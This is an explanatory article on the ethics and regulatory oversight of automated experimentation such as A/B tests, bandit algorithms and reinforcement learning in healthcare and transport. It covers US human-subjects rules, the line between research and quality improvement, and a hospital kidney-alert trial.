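# Oversight of automated experimentation on transport and healthcare systems

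## What automated experimentation is and why it is riskier in hospitals and on roads

In automated experimentation, a computer system chooses which action to try on whom, without a person approving each choice, and uses the results to choose later actions. Websites use it to pick headlines, layouts and advertisements. The same methods can time traffic lights, suggest routes to drivers, rank patients in an emergency department or adjust a drug dose. On roads and in hospitals, an action the system takes partly to learn can injure someone.

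The learner is the algorithm that chooses the actions and updates itself from the results. The operator is the hospital, road authority or company that runs the learner on a live service. *Engineering AI Systems* (2020), a research agenda for software engineers, notes that humans help improve such systems, although the mechanisms that run the experiments need no human involvement.

### A/B tests, bandits and reinforcement learning

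The A/B test is the simplest relative of these systems. An operator prepares two versions, or "arms", of something such as a sign-up page, randomly assigns each arriving person to one of them, and compares the results once enough people have taken part. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the version they got, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the version caused it. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* gives Google's trial of different shades of blue for advertising links as a paradigm case. In a plain A/B test, the split between versions stays fixed, and a person reads the result and decides what to do.

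A bandit algorithm moves the split while the test is running. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler facing several of them has to find out which pays best while already spending money on them. For each new person the learner compares the actions on their record so far, picks one, observes the result and updates the record. One common rule for the comparison is "optimism under uncertainty", which Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, explain as judging every action by the best case that the evidence still allows. In its simplest form the score of an action is

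average result so far + f / √n,

where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action and f sets how much weight ignorance gets. Take f = 1. Treatment A has succeeded in 80% of 100 patients and scores 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90. Treatment B has succeeded in about 70% of 16 patients and scores 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95. The next patient gets B, the treatment with the poorer record. If B keeps succeeding at 70%, its score drops below A's after about ten more patients, and the learner goes back to A.

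The learner's choice for those ten patients was exploration, which means trying an action to learn its effect even though another action looks better on present evidence. Using the action that looks best is exploitation. Many bandits, called contextual bandits, also take account of who the person is. Agarwal and Langford, of Microsoft Research, report that clicks on the news site MSN.com rose 26% when a contextual bandit began choosing articles for individual readers in January 2016.

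Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of actions, in which each action changes the situation in which the next is taken. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses a city's bridges and pipes to show how this differs from a bandit problem. If the city only wants to send this year's inspectors to the structures most in need of repair, a bandit algorithm is enough, because each inspection produces its own result. If the city wants a maintenance schedule, a repair today changes the condition of the bridge in every later year, so the learner needs a rule that picks an action for each condition to maximize the total reward over time. This total usually discounts future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a benefit ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same benefit now.

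Insulin dosing and the control of a series of traffic lights have the same structure as the maintenance problem. Experiments of this kind are hard to judge because a harmful trial action may do its damage several steps later, after other actions have followed it, and reviewers may not be able to tell from the log alone which action was to blame.

Exploring means giving some people the option that looks worse, but a system that never explores can get stuck on an option that is worse. Suppose a new triage rule is better than the old one, but the first few patients under it happen to do badly. A "greedy" learner, which always takes the action with the best record, drops the new rule. It then gets no more results that could correct the mistake, so every later patient gets the worse rule. Raghavan and colleagues note that greedy learners do badly in the worst case for this reason.

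They also show that deliberate exploration is not always necessary. If the people who arrive differ enough from one another, and what the learner finds out about one case carries over to others, that variety supplies much of the information that exploration would have provided. They prove that a greedy learner then does almost as well as any other. It is therefore fair to ask an operator who proposes to explore on patients whether the variety among those patients would teach the same thing. The proof assumes a simple linear relation between circumstances and results, which few clinical problems follow closely.

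### What one percentage point costs

If an A/B test has 10,000 people in each arm and one version performs one percentage point worse than the other, the worse arm has 100 fewer successes. In a test of sign-up pages, the company loses 100 sign-ups. A test of triage rules that measures survival can use the same software and arithmetic, but the same difference means 100 more deaths.

If a bandit sends only 10% of the same 20,000 people to the worse version, 2,000 people get it and the loss falls to 20. The table also includes the case in which there is no test and the operator happens to have chosen the worse version for everyone. Its last column assumes death rates of 5% and 6%.

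| How the 20,000 are assigned | People on the worse version | Sign-ups or lives lost | Difference found, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, everyone on the worse version | 20,000 | 200 | none |
| A/B test, even split | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 ± 0.6 points |
| Bandit, 10% on the worse version | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0 ± 1.1 points |

The bandit saves 80 lives but measures the difference between the rules less precisely. With only 2,000 people on the worse rule, the margin of error is wider than the difference, so the operator could not exclude that the two rules are equally good. Even that margin understates the possible error, since Henderson and colleagues point out that a plain average is biased when earlier results have influenced how the data were collected. A hospital that wants to publish a finding or convince other hospitals may have reason to prefer the even split despite the additional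 deaths, while a hospital concerned only with its own patients may not.

Twenty people still die who would have lived under the better rule. Nobody could have identified them beforehand, and they gain nothing from the knowledge their deaths produce. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one. This is easy to accept on a news site, because today's reader returns tomorrow and benefits from what the site learned. A patient with a ruptured artery usually does not return to benefit from improved treatment.

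### The 2016 paper and the Facebook study

In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Fernando Diaz and Hanna Wallach, a group of Microsoft researchers and collaborators, argued that large-scale experiments on users were not new in computer science, but that autonomous systems for running them raised unanswered questions. They called these questions urgent because large populations depend on the infrastructure involved, such as transport and healthcare. On the project's page, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), Microsoft complained that there was very little debate on the matter, even among scientists.

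Their questions concern how to design such systems, how the systems affect users, and why some common mitigations don't work well on them. In the slides for their talk, Bird and colleagues apply three principles of research ethics. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimising the risk to them, and justice means distributing that risk fairly.

Familiar safeguards fit a learner badly because they depend on describing an experiment in advance. An ethics board, the committee that reviews proposed research on people, approves a written protocol, and a consent form describes what will happen to the person who signs it. A learner chooses what to try next based on the results so far, so before it starts, anyone can describe at most the range of actions open to it and the rule it uses to choose among them.

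One of the paper's examples was a navigation service whose exploration might burden some groups of drivers more than others. Raghavan and colleagues turned this into a small mathematical model. Everyone is travelling to the same place over one of two bridges, and the algorithm has to learn which is quicker. The majority, 95% of travellers, start where they can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty of them, or 0.25% of all travellers, can take either.

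A learner that follows optimism under uncertainty soon has plenty of data on the top bridge, all of it from the majority, and little on the bottom one. It therefore sends the few travellers who can use either bridge across the bottom one to learn more about it. If the top bridge is quicker, these travellers lose time that they would not have lost if the learner had served only the minority. If the bottom bridge is quicker, the majority's presence has helped them. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can come close to the better of these outcomes in both situations, because the data do not distinguish the situations well enough. The example is simplified, and they found that the harm to the minority almost disappears when travellers' circumstances vary enough. But it shows that unequal burdens can arise even when the data contain no prejudice and the best route is the same for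 everybody.

Bird and colleagues wrote after a controversy over an experiment on Facebook. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether moods spread between users. The company reduced the number of positive or negative posts in some people's News Feeds and checked whether their own posts became gloomier or more cheerful. Mollen (2024) describes the controversy in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*. Users had not known of the manipulation or agreed to it. Researchers at Cornell University, who worked on the data, approached their ethics board, which judged that no review was necessary because Facebook had already collected the data. After a public outcry, the journal printed an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about informed consent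 and the opportunity to opt out.

By the definition above, the Facebook study was not automated experimentation, because researchers fixed the manipulation in advance and one user's results did not decide what the next user saw. *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* (2016) argues that the debate had focused too narrowly on openly psychological studies like this one. It counts tests that merely aim to improve a technical system as experiments on people too, including deliberate slow-downs of web pages and algorithms that explore and exploit. The Facebook case is useful here because its stakes were low. A user's mood might dip, but the user could close the page and the company could restore the old feed within the day.

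### What changes in a hospital or on a road

The plainest difference is that experiments in hospitals and on roads can injure people. On 18 March 2018, an Uber automated vehicle on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) uses the case to show the danger of exploration in public. The mathematics of bandits does not naturally account for such an event. Its usual measure is regret, the total shortfall compared with always taking the best action, so later gains can offset early losses. This is sensible for counting clicks, but with patients, exploration also conflicts with a clinician's obligation to treat each one as well as possible, as *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) observes. The same paper adds that refusing to explore also harms people, because it slows learning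 and leaves some groups without evidence about what works for them.

People also cannot easily avoid hospitals and roads where tests are running. An unconscious patient does not choose the hospital, and a commuter may have only one junction between home and work. When a test annoys the users of a website, some of them leave, and the company can see from the drop in users that something is wrong. An emergency department with a bad triage rule stays full, so its managers do not get this warning.

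Experiments can also put bystanders at risk, meaning people who do not use the service under test. The woman in Tempe, for example, was a pedestrian. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) lists disregard for non-users among the common side effects of optimising systems, along with shifting the risks of exploration onto users and their surroundings. A learning system improves whatever its operator sets it to measure. If that is the travel time of a navigation app's customers, the calculation leaves out the noise, fumes and danger on the residential street they now drive through.

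A click follows a headline within seconds, but results in these settings come late, and the worst of them are rare. Henderson and colleagues use the term "advertisement fallacy" for applying methods that worked in online advertising unchanged to public services, where decisions often come in batches and their results much later. In the triage example, suppose that 500 patients arrive each day and that the outcome is survival at thirty days. The learner has assigned 15,000 of its 20,000 patients by the time the first complete results come in. If it split them evenly, 7,500 were on the worse rule and 75 of them have died because of it. Most of the benefit that made the bandit attractive is gone. The operator could let the learner use an earlier signal, such as blood pressure after an hour, but then it would learn to improve blood pressure rather than survival.

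Delay can distort the evidence as well as postpone it. Henderson and colleagues give the example of audits, which produce results sooner for small facilities than for large ones. In a hospital, the records of patients who go home after two days are complete long before those of patients who spend a month in intensive care, so the early data overrepresent mild cases.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose a fatal error occurs once in 10,000 cases under one version and twice in 10,000 under the other. With 10,000 people in each arm, the more dangerous version would show no deaths about one time in seven. Neither the learning algorithm nor a committee looking at the same figures would then have any reason to avoid it.

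The last difference is that people on roads and in hospitals affect each other's outcomes. An A/B test gives a clean comparison only if the version one person gets doesn't change the outcome for anyone else. Two readers can see different headlines without affecting each other, but drivers share the roads, so a route that helps those who follow it may delay the rest. Navigation services are now so widespread that Google Research asks whether road traffic could be managed as a single system, as airspace is. Patients share beds, scanners and nurses. If rule B moves its patients up a queue in which rule A's patients are also waiting, B will look better even if the hospital treats patients no faster overall, in which case switching everyone to B would bring no gain.

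### Where the contrast is weak

Few people would worry about some hospital experiments, such as comparing two wordings of an appointment reminder or two layouts of a car-park sign. Even these need some caution, because an intervention can look harmless and turn out otherwise, as on-screen kidney-injury alerts did in one trial. Consumer experiments can also have serious effects. Researchers at Imperial College London cite LinkedIn, which put 20 million workers through thousands of experiments over five years without their knowledge and affected their chances of getting a job. A lost job offer is hard to reverse, and few of those affected could have known there was an experiment to opt out of.

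Mollen argues that both research that requires ethics review and research that doesn't include risky and harmless studies. The sector alone is therefore a poor guide to a test's risk. The five differences work better as questions about a particular test: whether the worst outcome can be undone, who can refuse, who else it could affect, how soon the result arrives, and whether one person's assignment affects another's outcome. The answers are reassuring on nearly all of these for the reminder letter but worrying on several for LinkedIn's experiments.

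A broader objection is that suspicion of experiments is misplaced. In a post published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a legal scholar calls this suspicion the "A/B illusion". People see risk and an imbalance of power in a test of A against B, but not when someone powerful imposes an untested A on everyone. The scholar argues that the test is sometimes more ethical, even without consent. The first row of the table supports this argument. The unexamined bad rule causes 200 deaths, twice as many as the A/B test, and continues to cause deaths after the 20,000th patient.

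The argument is strong when the operator could properly have adopted either version outright and nobody knows which is better. It weakens as the evidence for the existing practice grows, and in a hospital version A is often a treatment backed by decades of trials. The argument covers a bandit that chooses between two accepted drugs, but not a reinforcement learner that tests a dose no doctor would have prescribed, because without the experiment no patient would have received that dose.

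### Three cases that need different oversight

In these sectors, "experiment" can mean at least three arrangements, and an approval that suits one can fail to address the danger in another.

One form of automated experimentation is a learner that updates while in service. *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a general-purpose version that combines exploration, logging and online learning, and works for any discrete set of choices and any measure of reward. If such a learner controls a ward's alerts, the rule in force on Friday may differ from the one a committee examined on Monday. Because there is no final version to approve, a reviewer has to judge the limits within which the rule may change, and someone has to monitor how it changes.

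Another kind of experiment is a developer's test of a fixed system on the public. An automated vehicle's software may stay the same throughout a test drive, and a diagnostic model may read scans for six months without changing. The system does not try actions in order to learn from them. The danger is that nobody yet knows how it behaves in conditions its developer did not foresee, and the safeguard is often a human who is supposed to step in. That safeguard failed in Tempe. Raji and Dobbe report that the test driver was looking at a phone, and that Uber's managers could check drivers' conduct after the fact but rarely did. Because the system does not change during the test, a reviewer can examine the exact version in use and the arrangements for supervising it.

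In the remaining case, a fleet in ordinary use supplies the data for training the next version. According to Raji and Dobbe, Tesla collects data from the cars it has sold, trains new models on that data and sends the update to all its vehicles at once. Because the learning happens at the company between releases, each release gives a regulator a natural point to intervene, which a continuously updating learner lacks. But this method also loses the bandit's one built-in way to limit harm, which is to try an action on a small share of people and back away from it if it turns out badly. A faulty update reaches every car in the fleet at once unless the company staggers the release.

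Raji and Dobbe discuss both Uber and Tesla under safe exploration because both put pedestrians and other drivers at risk to gather data. That fairly describes who carries the risk. Strictly, though, only the learner that updates in service is automated experimentation, since neither company's car chose a manoeuvre because its outcome would be informative. There is still some case for the looser usage. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that regulators can no longer assume an experiment is a bounded activity affecting a single, visible group, now that software companies keep their products in "continual beta" and watch what users do with them.

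These cases can overlap, and a system can change from one to another. Uber's test vehicles tested existing software on public roads and collected data for the next version on the same drives. A triage model that a hospital approved as a fixed system becomes a learning system once its supplier turns on nightly retraining and lets the model vary its own recommendations, though the nurse's screen may look the same.

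## Deciding whether a system's activity counts as research

Before an operator uses a learning system on patients or drivers, someone has to decide what kind of activity it is. Research on people usually needs an ethics board's approval, but quality improvement (an organisation's effort to improve its own service) and ordinary operation usually do not. The same software can fit any of these categories, so whether anyone independent reviews the risk may depend on which one is chosen.

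### The Common Rule's definition and its reach

In the United States, whether an activity counts as research depends mainly on the Common Rule, a regulation that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with other federal agencies. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The rule does not define "generalizable", but it is usually read as meaning that the knowledge holds beyond the people and places studied. An activity that meets the definition is research whatever the organisation calls it, so a service programme can contain research.

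The research must also involve human subjects. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or by using private records that identify them. Intervening includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, so an investigator can do it without meeting the person. A developer who trains a triage model on old hospital records stripped of names is outside the rule. But once the model chooses how nurses treat arriving patients and the developer studies the results, that is an intervention, and removing the names no longer takes the work outside the rule.

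The Common Rule covers research on human subjects only if a federal agency that has adopted the rule conducts, supports or regulates the work. A hospital that uses a federal grant to test a triage system that learns has to comply. It may have to comply even without the grant, because institutions that take federal research money give the government a written assurance that they will follow the rule, and some extend that assurance to research they pay for themselves. The rule does not cover a navigation company that tests routes on its own customers with its own money, even if the routes are dangerous, because the company has no federal sponsor and has given no such assurance.

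Privately funded studies of medical products are the main exception, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its own rules on human subjects to studies of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever pays. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a federally funded study of such a product may have to satisfy both the FDA's rules and the Common Rule. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* (2022) proposed to bring the two sets of rules closer together, but the agency had not finalised the proposal by April 2026.

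The 2018 version of the Common Rule was still in force then, and HHS has since moved towards changing it. According to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS is considering wider exemptions for some low-risk research and easier review of very small changes to a study's protocol. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, put the revision at the proposed-rule stage in July, under the number 0937-AA16. Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, reported on 20 September that HHS was still working on the text. FDA also wants a single ethics board to review each study that runs at several sites. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access* (2026) describes that plan and warns that most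 of the wider reform package, announced in June, consists of proposals and non-binding drafts.

Making small protocol changes easier to approve could matter a good deal for learning systems. A system that updates every night makes a small change each time, and a year of these changes can add up to a different treatment policy. If a board may approve each update with little review, it needs another occasion to review the cumulative change.

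### Research or quality improvement

HHS advises hospitals to ask four questions in order: whether the activity is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether an exemption applies, and whether HHS supports the work or an assurance covers it. The advice is not binding and predates the 2018 version of the rule, but the department still stands by it. In the department's examples, hospitals that adopt a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors and check their charts to see whether errors fell are not doing research. A hospital that introduces an untested treatment may well be doing research if it also collects patients' outcomes to establish scientifically how well the treatment works. Plans to publish do not settle whether an activity is research, since people publish accounts of work that was not research, and some research goes unpublished.

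Much hospital experimentation lies between those ends. At NYU Langone Health in New York, staff randomly compared versions of routines that the hospital already used, such as letters, phone scripts and on-screen prompts. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019), in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, report ten such projects in the first year. Rewording a prompt led clinicians to prescribe more medication to help patients quit smoking, and changing a few sentences in a phone script shortened calls and increased bookings for annual check-ups. Other tests found that the hospital's appointment-reminder letters had no effect and that its phone calls to discharged patients did not reduce readmissions. The hospital treated these projects as quality improvement. That is reasonable for a phone script, but many hospitals call patients after discharge, and a finding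 about those calls that interests all of them looks a lot like generalizable knowledge.

OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, also described their study as quality improvement, but they sought and received approval from an ethics committee in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that checks their decisions during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, and others worked without it. Independent doctors who rated visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. An error in this study could mean a missed diagnosis, so there was much more reason for outside review than in a test of phone scripts with the same label.

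A Norwegian committee let a trial of a 20-item surgical safety checklist in two hospitals go ahead as service improvement. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another in random order, and researchers compared complications and deaths within thirty days of surgery. The committee advised that using routine, anonymised patient data for this needed neither further approval nor patients' consent. Goldstein, Weijer and colleagues, who describe the trial in *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* (2018), think the committee was wrong, because the researchers wanted to add to the evidence for hospitals everywhere and were intervening on the surgeons, whose own interests the committee overlooked. A surgeon can hardly refuse to take part if the hospital's managers have agreed to the study and a nurse is recording the surgeon's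 compliance.

In all of these projects, people designed the comparisons and read the results, and no algorithm decided who got which version. The projects all counted as improvement work, but that label did not determine whether an ethics committee had to approve them.

### Why the test fails for a learner

The Common Rule defines research by what an activity is designed to do, and a learning system is designed both to treat patients and to collect data. When it gives the next patient the less-tried treatment, it does both in the same act. *Learning health care systems* (Wouters, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2020) describes hospital systems in which an algorithm recommends a treatment, receives the outcome and recalibrates itself for the next patient, producing knowledge that others can use as a by-product. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried something similar for lung cancer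 patients when its specialists have no single recommendation. That programme ran under a study protocol, so ordinary research review could deal with it. Oversight becomes harder when such a system becomes routine care and the protocol lapses.

The term "generalizable" is no easier to apply. Suppose a supplier installs a learning triage system in one hospital, solely to shorten that hospital's queues, and a year later copies what the system has learned into forty other hospitals. The knowledge has now spread beyond the patients who produced it, but those patients were treated just as they would have been if it had stayed in the first hospital. A test that counts the activity as research only after the knowledge is copied cannot have protected them.

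Fiscella, Tobin and colleagues (2015) also argue, in *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research*, that nearly every hospital improvement project generalises somewhat, if only from the patients observed to the next ones, so there is no natural place to draw a line. Asking project leaders about their intentions does not help much either, since those who want to avoid an ethics board have a reason to describe their aims as local. Rigorous methods are no better as a criterion, because a national health plan may randomise thousands of members simply to avoid rolling out a useless programme to the rest.

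Some institutions use checklists to decide whether a project is research. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* lists signs of research, including randomisation, a protocol with a fixed method, population and period, a delay before anyone acts on the results, outside funding, and more than minimal risk. (An IRB, or institutional review board, is the American name for an ethics board.) Minimal risk means no more than the risk of daily life or routine examinations. A system that learns as it runs fits this list badly. Its method shifts, it has no closing date, and it acts on results at once, all of which count towards classing it as quality improvement. It may not randomise either, because a bandit algorithm that follows optimism under uncertainty makes no random choices. If the hospital also pays for the system from its own budget, risk may be the main sign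 left that could mark it as research.

Even if the operator decides that the learner is research, the written protocol is still a problem. Reid and Greene (2023), in *Gathering speed and countering tensions in the rapid learning health system*, observe that researchers can change an approved protocol only by submitting an amendment, which they regard as incompatible with care that changes frequently in response to new findings. Taken literally, the requirement would mean nightly amendments for a learner that retrains every night. One remedy they mention is a master protocol, which sets out in advance a common framework for several changing interventions. The equivalent for a learner would be for the board to approve the permitted actions and the rule for choosing among them, and to set a date or event that triggers another review.

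Operators can also use a plainer test than the rule's, which is whether the system will explore by giving anyone an option that looks worse for them in order to learn something for others. Goldstein and colleagues explain the special protections for research by the fact that it exposes people to risk at least partly for other people's benefit, and exploration does the same. Exploration is also easier to verify than intent, because an engineer can check the settings to see whether it is on and how often it happens. A greedy learner, which always chooses the option that looks best, would pass this test even if it was working from poor data and could lock in a harmful rule, so its operator still has to consider that risk separately.

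### Should care and research have separate oversight?

If the boundary is this hard to find, one response is to stop relying on it. In 2007 the US Institute of Medicine called for a "learning health care system", in which hospitals study their own care continuously and feed the results back into practice. Ruth Faden and colleagues later proposed an ethics for such a system that drops the distinction between research and practice. As Goldstein and colleagues summarise it, it consists of seven obligations:

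1. Respect patients' rights and dignity.
2. Respect clinicians' judgment.
3. Give each patient optimal clinical care.
4. Spare patients risks and burdens that lie outside their clinical care.
5. Work against inequalities in health.
6. Keep learning in ways that improve care and the health system.
7. Support the shared aim of raising the quality and value of care.

Researchers, clinicians, administrators and those who pay for care have all seven obligations. Patients have only the last, which is the controversial one because it obliges them to take part in low-risk learning. A panel separate from the ethics board would decide whether a project poses only minimal risk and does not interfere with patients' values. If so, the hospital could make the project part of ordinary care and inform the public without asking each patient for consent.

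Exploration gives some patients the treatment that looks worse on present evidence, so the third obligation, to provide each patient with optimal care, conflicts directly with the sixth, to learn continuously. Faden and colleagues expect such conflicts and would resolve them by showing that one obligation matters more in the circumstances or that both can be partly met. That is easy when the choice is between two reminder letters, but when it is between two doses, the panel still faces the same hard judgment that an ethics board faces now.

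Fiscella and colleagues offer the most practical version of a merged system, in which improvement projects and improvement research would go through the same process, with scrutiny scaled to risk. The project leader would write about one page on the main ethical issues, and a trained reviewer would either approve the project or refer it to a committee, ideally within days and at most within a week. A second committee member would audit a sample of these decisions. Fiscella and colleagues object that under the present system a risky project labelled "improvement" may get hardly any independent review, while a harmless one labelled "research" waits for months. Alberta already uses a screening tool based on a similar premise, that every improvement project raises ethical issues but only some need a full committee.

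Goldstein and colleagues reply that the distinction between research and practice protects people. A clinician's duty is to the patient, but a researcher also wants to answer a question, and review exists because these aims can conflict. Goldstein and colleagues see no convincing reason why patients should be obliged to participate, and they point out that Faden and colleagues do not explain how the new framework would fit existing law. They propose that the ethics board stay in charge of anything that meets the definition of research. In doubtful cases, investigators would have to get the board's written decision before starting.

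The two sides agree more on procedure than on principle. Goldstein and colleagues, like Fiscella and colleagues, want quick review for low-risk studies and intensive review for dangerous ones. They disagree about whether patients have a duty to participate and about who should check projects that nobody would define as research. On the second point, Fiscella and colleagues have the better case for learning systems, because such a system can do serious harm even when its operator truthfully calls the project service improvement. One can accept a single entry point for review without accepting that patients have a duty to be experimented on.

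But a one-page form captures the risk only on the day someone fills it in. The phone scripts at NYU Langone did not change during each test, so a reviewer could assess them once. Wouters and colleagues note that systems which steer treatment carry physical risks as well as the privacy risks of systems that only analyse records, and a change of settings can turn a learner from one kind into the other. A quick approval therefore needs to specify which changes cancel it, such as a new action the learner can take or a new group of patients.

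### Five cases

The answers below are for American operators and cover federal rules on research with human subjects. State law and institutional policy may require more. In the European Union, the question is instead whether the activity is real-world testing under the AI Act.

| System | Research on human subjects? | Who must review it |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit choosing a clinic's reminder messages | Usually not | No outside body |
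| Sepsis alert switched on at random | Usually | An ethics board, if federal support, an assurance or FDA's rules apply |
| Insulin-dosing learner | Yes | An ethics board under FDA's rules, whoever pays |
| Self-adjusting traffic signal | Usually not | No ethics board; the road authority decides |
| Navigation app that varies routes | Often, by the definition | Nobody, if the company pays for it alone |

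The clinic can treat its reminder bandit as improvement rather than research, because the bandit chooses among wordings the clinic could have sent to everyone, and the clinic's aim is to get more of its own patients to turn up. This is close to what NYU Langone did. A manager should still record why the clinic considers it improvement and approve the list of messages, since a bandit rewarded for attendance will favour a frightening message if the list includes one. If the clinic takes a federal grant to find out which wording works for patients in general, the work becomes research and an ethics board would have to review it, though one member could probably do this.

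A hospital has bought software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and switches it on for a random half of patients to see whether fewer die. This A/B test fits HHS's warning that an untested intervention, combined with the collection of outcomes as scientific evidence, may be research. If the hospital has federal support for the study or a broad assurance, its ethics board must review the study and decide whether to waive consent. FDA's rules may require the same if the software counts as a medical device. A privately funded hospital with none of these links has no federal duty to seek review, but relying on that would be unwise when the outcome is death. The board should count the doctors and nurses as participants too, because the alerts change how they work and the study may record how they respond.

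**The insulin learner** falls under FDA's rules, which depend on whether someone is testing a regulated product on people. Insulin and software that sets its dose are both regulated products. The argument over generalizable knowledge therefore hardly matters here, and a company cannot avoid the ethics board by describing the trial as an improvement to its own service. If the trial receives federal money, the Common Rule applies as well. The position changes only when FDA has authorised the learning version for ordinary use, and then only within the limits of that authorisation.

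The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* lists the Department of Transportation among the agencies that share the Common Rule, so a road experiment with federal support can fall under it. Whether an experiment with an automated traffic signal does depends on what the sensors record. If the signal only counts cars and adjusts its green time, it collects information about traffic, and it is hard to name a living person whom that information is about. If the city tracks phones or number plates to measure individual journeys, the data is about identifiable people, and the case for review is much stronger. One could argue that even the signal that only counts cars involves human subjects, because it changes the surroundings of everyone who crosses the junction, which the rule counts as intervention. The head of the agency concerned has the final say in doubtful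 cases. The question does not normally arise when a city pays for its own signals, so an elderly pedestrian given four seconds less to cross has to rely on the road authority's engineers for protection.

The navigation app company sends some drivers down a less-used road to learn how long it takes. It assigns identifiable people to different routes, records their journeys and may use what it learns in other cities, so the activity could easily meet both definitions. It still doesn't need ethics board review, because no federal agency pays for it, no assurance covers it and a route is not a medical product. Of the five operators, this one may affect the most people, including residents of the less-used road who have never installed the app. A partnership with a university could involve that university's ethics board, though Cornell's board did not review the Facebook study.

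## Estimating the harm before anyone is exposed

Whichever committee reviews an experiment, someone must first judge how much harm it could do. That judgment can be wrong even for software that seems harmless. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in the Yale New Haven hospital system of a pop-up message that alerted clinicians when a patient had acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function. The condition causes no symptoms, and hospitals record it in fewer than half of the patients who have it.

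The trial was an ordinary A/B test of one fixed alert. Over 22 months, software enrolled 6,030 inpatients at six hospitals and randomly chose whether each patient's clinicians would see the alert. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, a difference well within chance. The death rate was 8.9% in both groups. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 (8.6%) under usual care.

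Two ethics boards had classed the trial as minimal risk and let the researchers enrol patients without asking them. Wilson explained why in a BMJ opinion piece, *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021). The alert only gathered facts already in the patient's chart, and its suggested orders were all low-risk steps such as a urine test. Wilson told Coons, who covered the trial for the publisher Relias Media, that the reviewers discussed whether an inexperienced intern might react badly to the message. In the end they asked whether the alert supplied new information or directed a particular treatment, and it did neither.

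The monitoring was poorly suited to catching a problem at the two small, non-teaching hospitals. An outside safety board looked at the results four times but never separately for each hospital. Its one formal interim analysis took place halfway through recruitment, before either of the two had enrolled anyone.

There are good reasons for caution about the deaths. The two hospitals supplied only 765 patients, 13% of the total. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, and they added a formal test for differences before the alerts began at these two, but they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six. Multiplying the reported P value of 0.003 by 15, a crude correction for this, gives 0.045, which is borderline. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert than without it,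 so anyone who accepts the harm as real has to explain why the same message did no damage there.

However, the 8.6% death rate under usual care matched the rate at those two hospitals before the trial, so unusually low mortality in the comparison group does not explain the gap. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not eliminate the increase. Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating", but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which a subgroup result cannot establish. In The BMJ, Wilson writes that the assumption may not have held in every case, which fits the evidence better.

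### What the reviewers could not have foreseen

The ethics boards assessed an alert, but any harm would have come from what clinicians did after reading it. The researchers had left intravenous fluids off the list of suggested orders because fluids carry more risk. Clinicians who saw the alert still ordered fluids more often, for 38.4% of patients compared with 34.8%. A reviewer of a software change therefore needs to ask how it will change what people do, including things the software doesn't suggest.

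Wilson mainly suspected fluids, but the extra fluid did not explain the deaths. Neither did drugs, kidney consultations or the number of other alerts clinicians had to attend to. The researchers examined every death at the two hospitals and found no common cause. If they could not find a mechanism afterwards, with complete records, a committee could hardly have found one in advance. A committee's failure to think of a way an experiment could hurt patients is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

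Earlier results would not have settled the matter either. In a previous trial of kidney alerts at another hospital, 7.7% of the alert group and 7.1% of the control group died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in the UK that found no change in mortality across 24,059 episodes of kidney injury. In another study they cite, which compared 64,512 patients before and after one hospital system introduced decision support, mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4%, but the study could not separate the effect of the software from other improvements in care.

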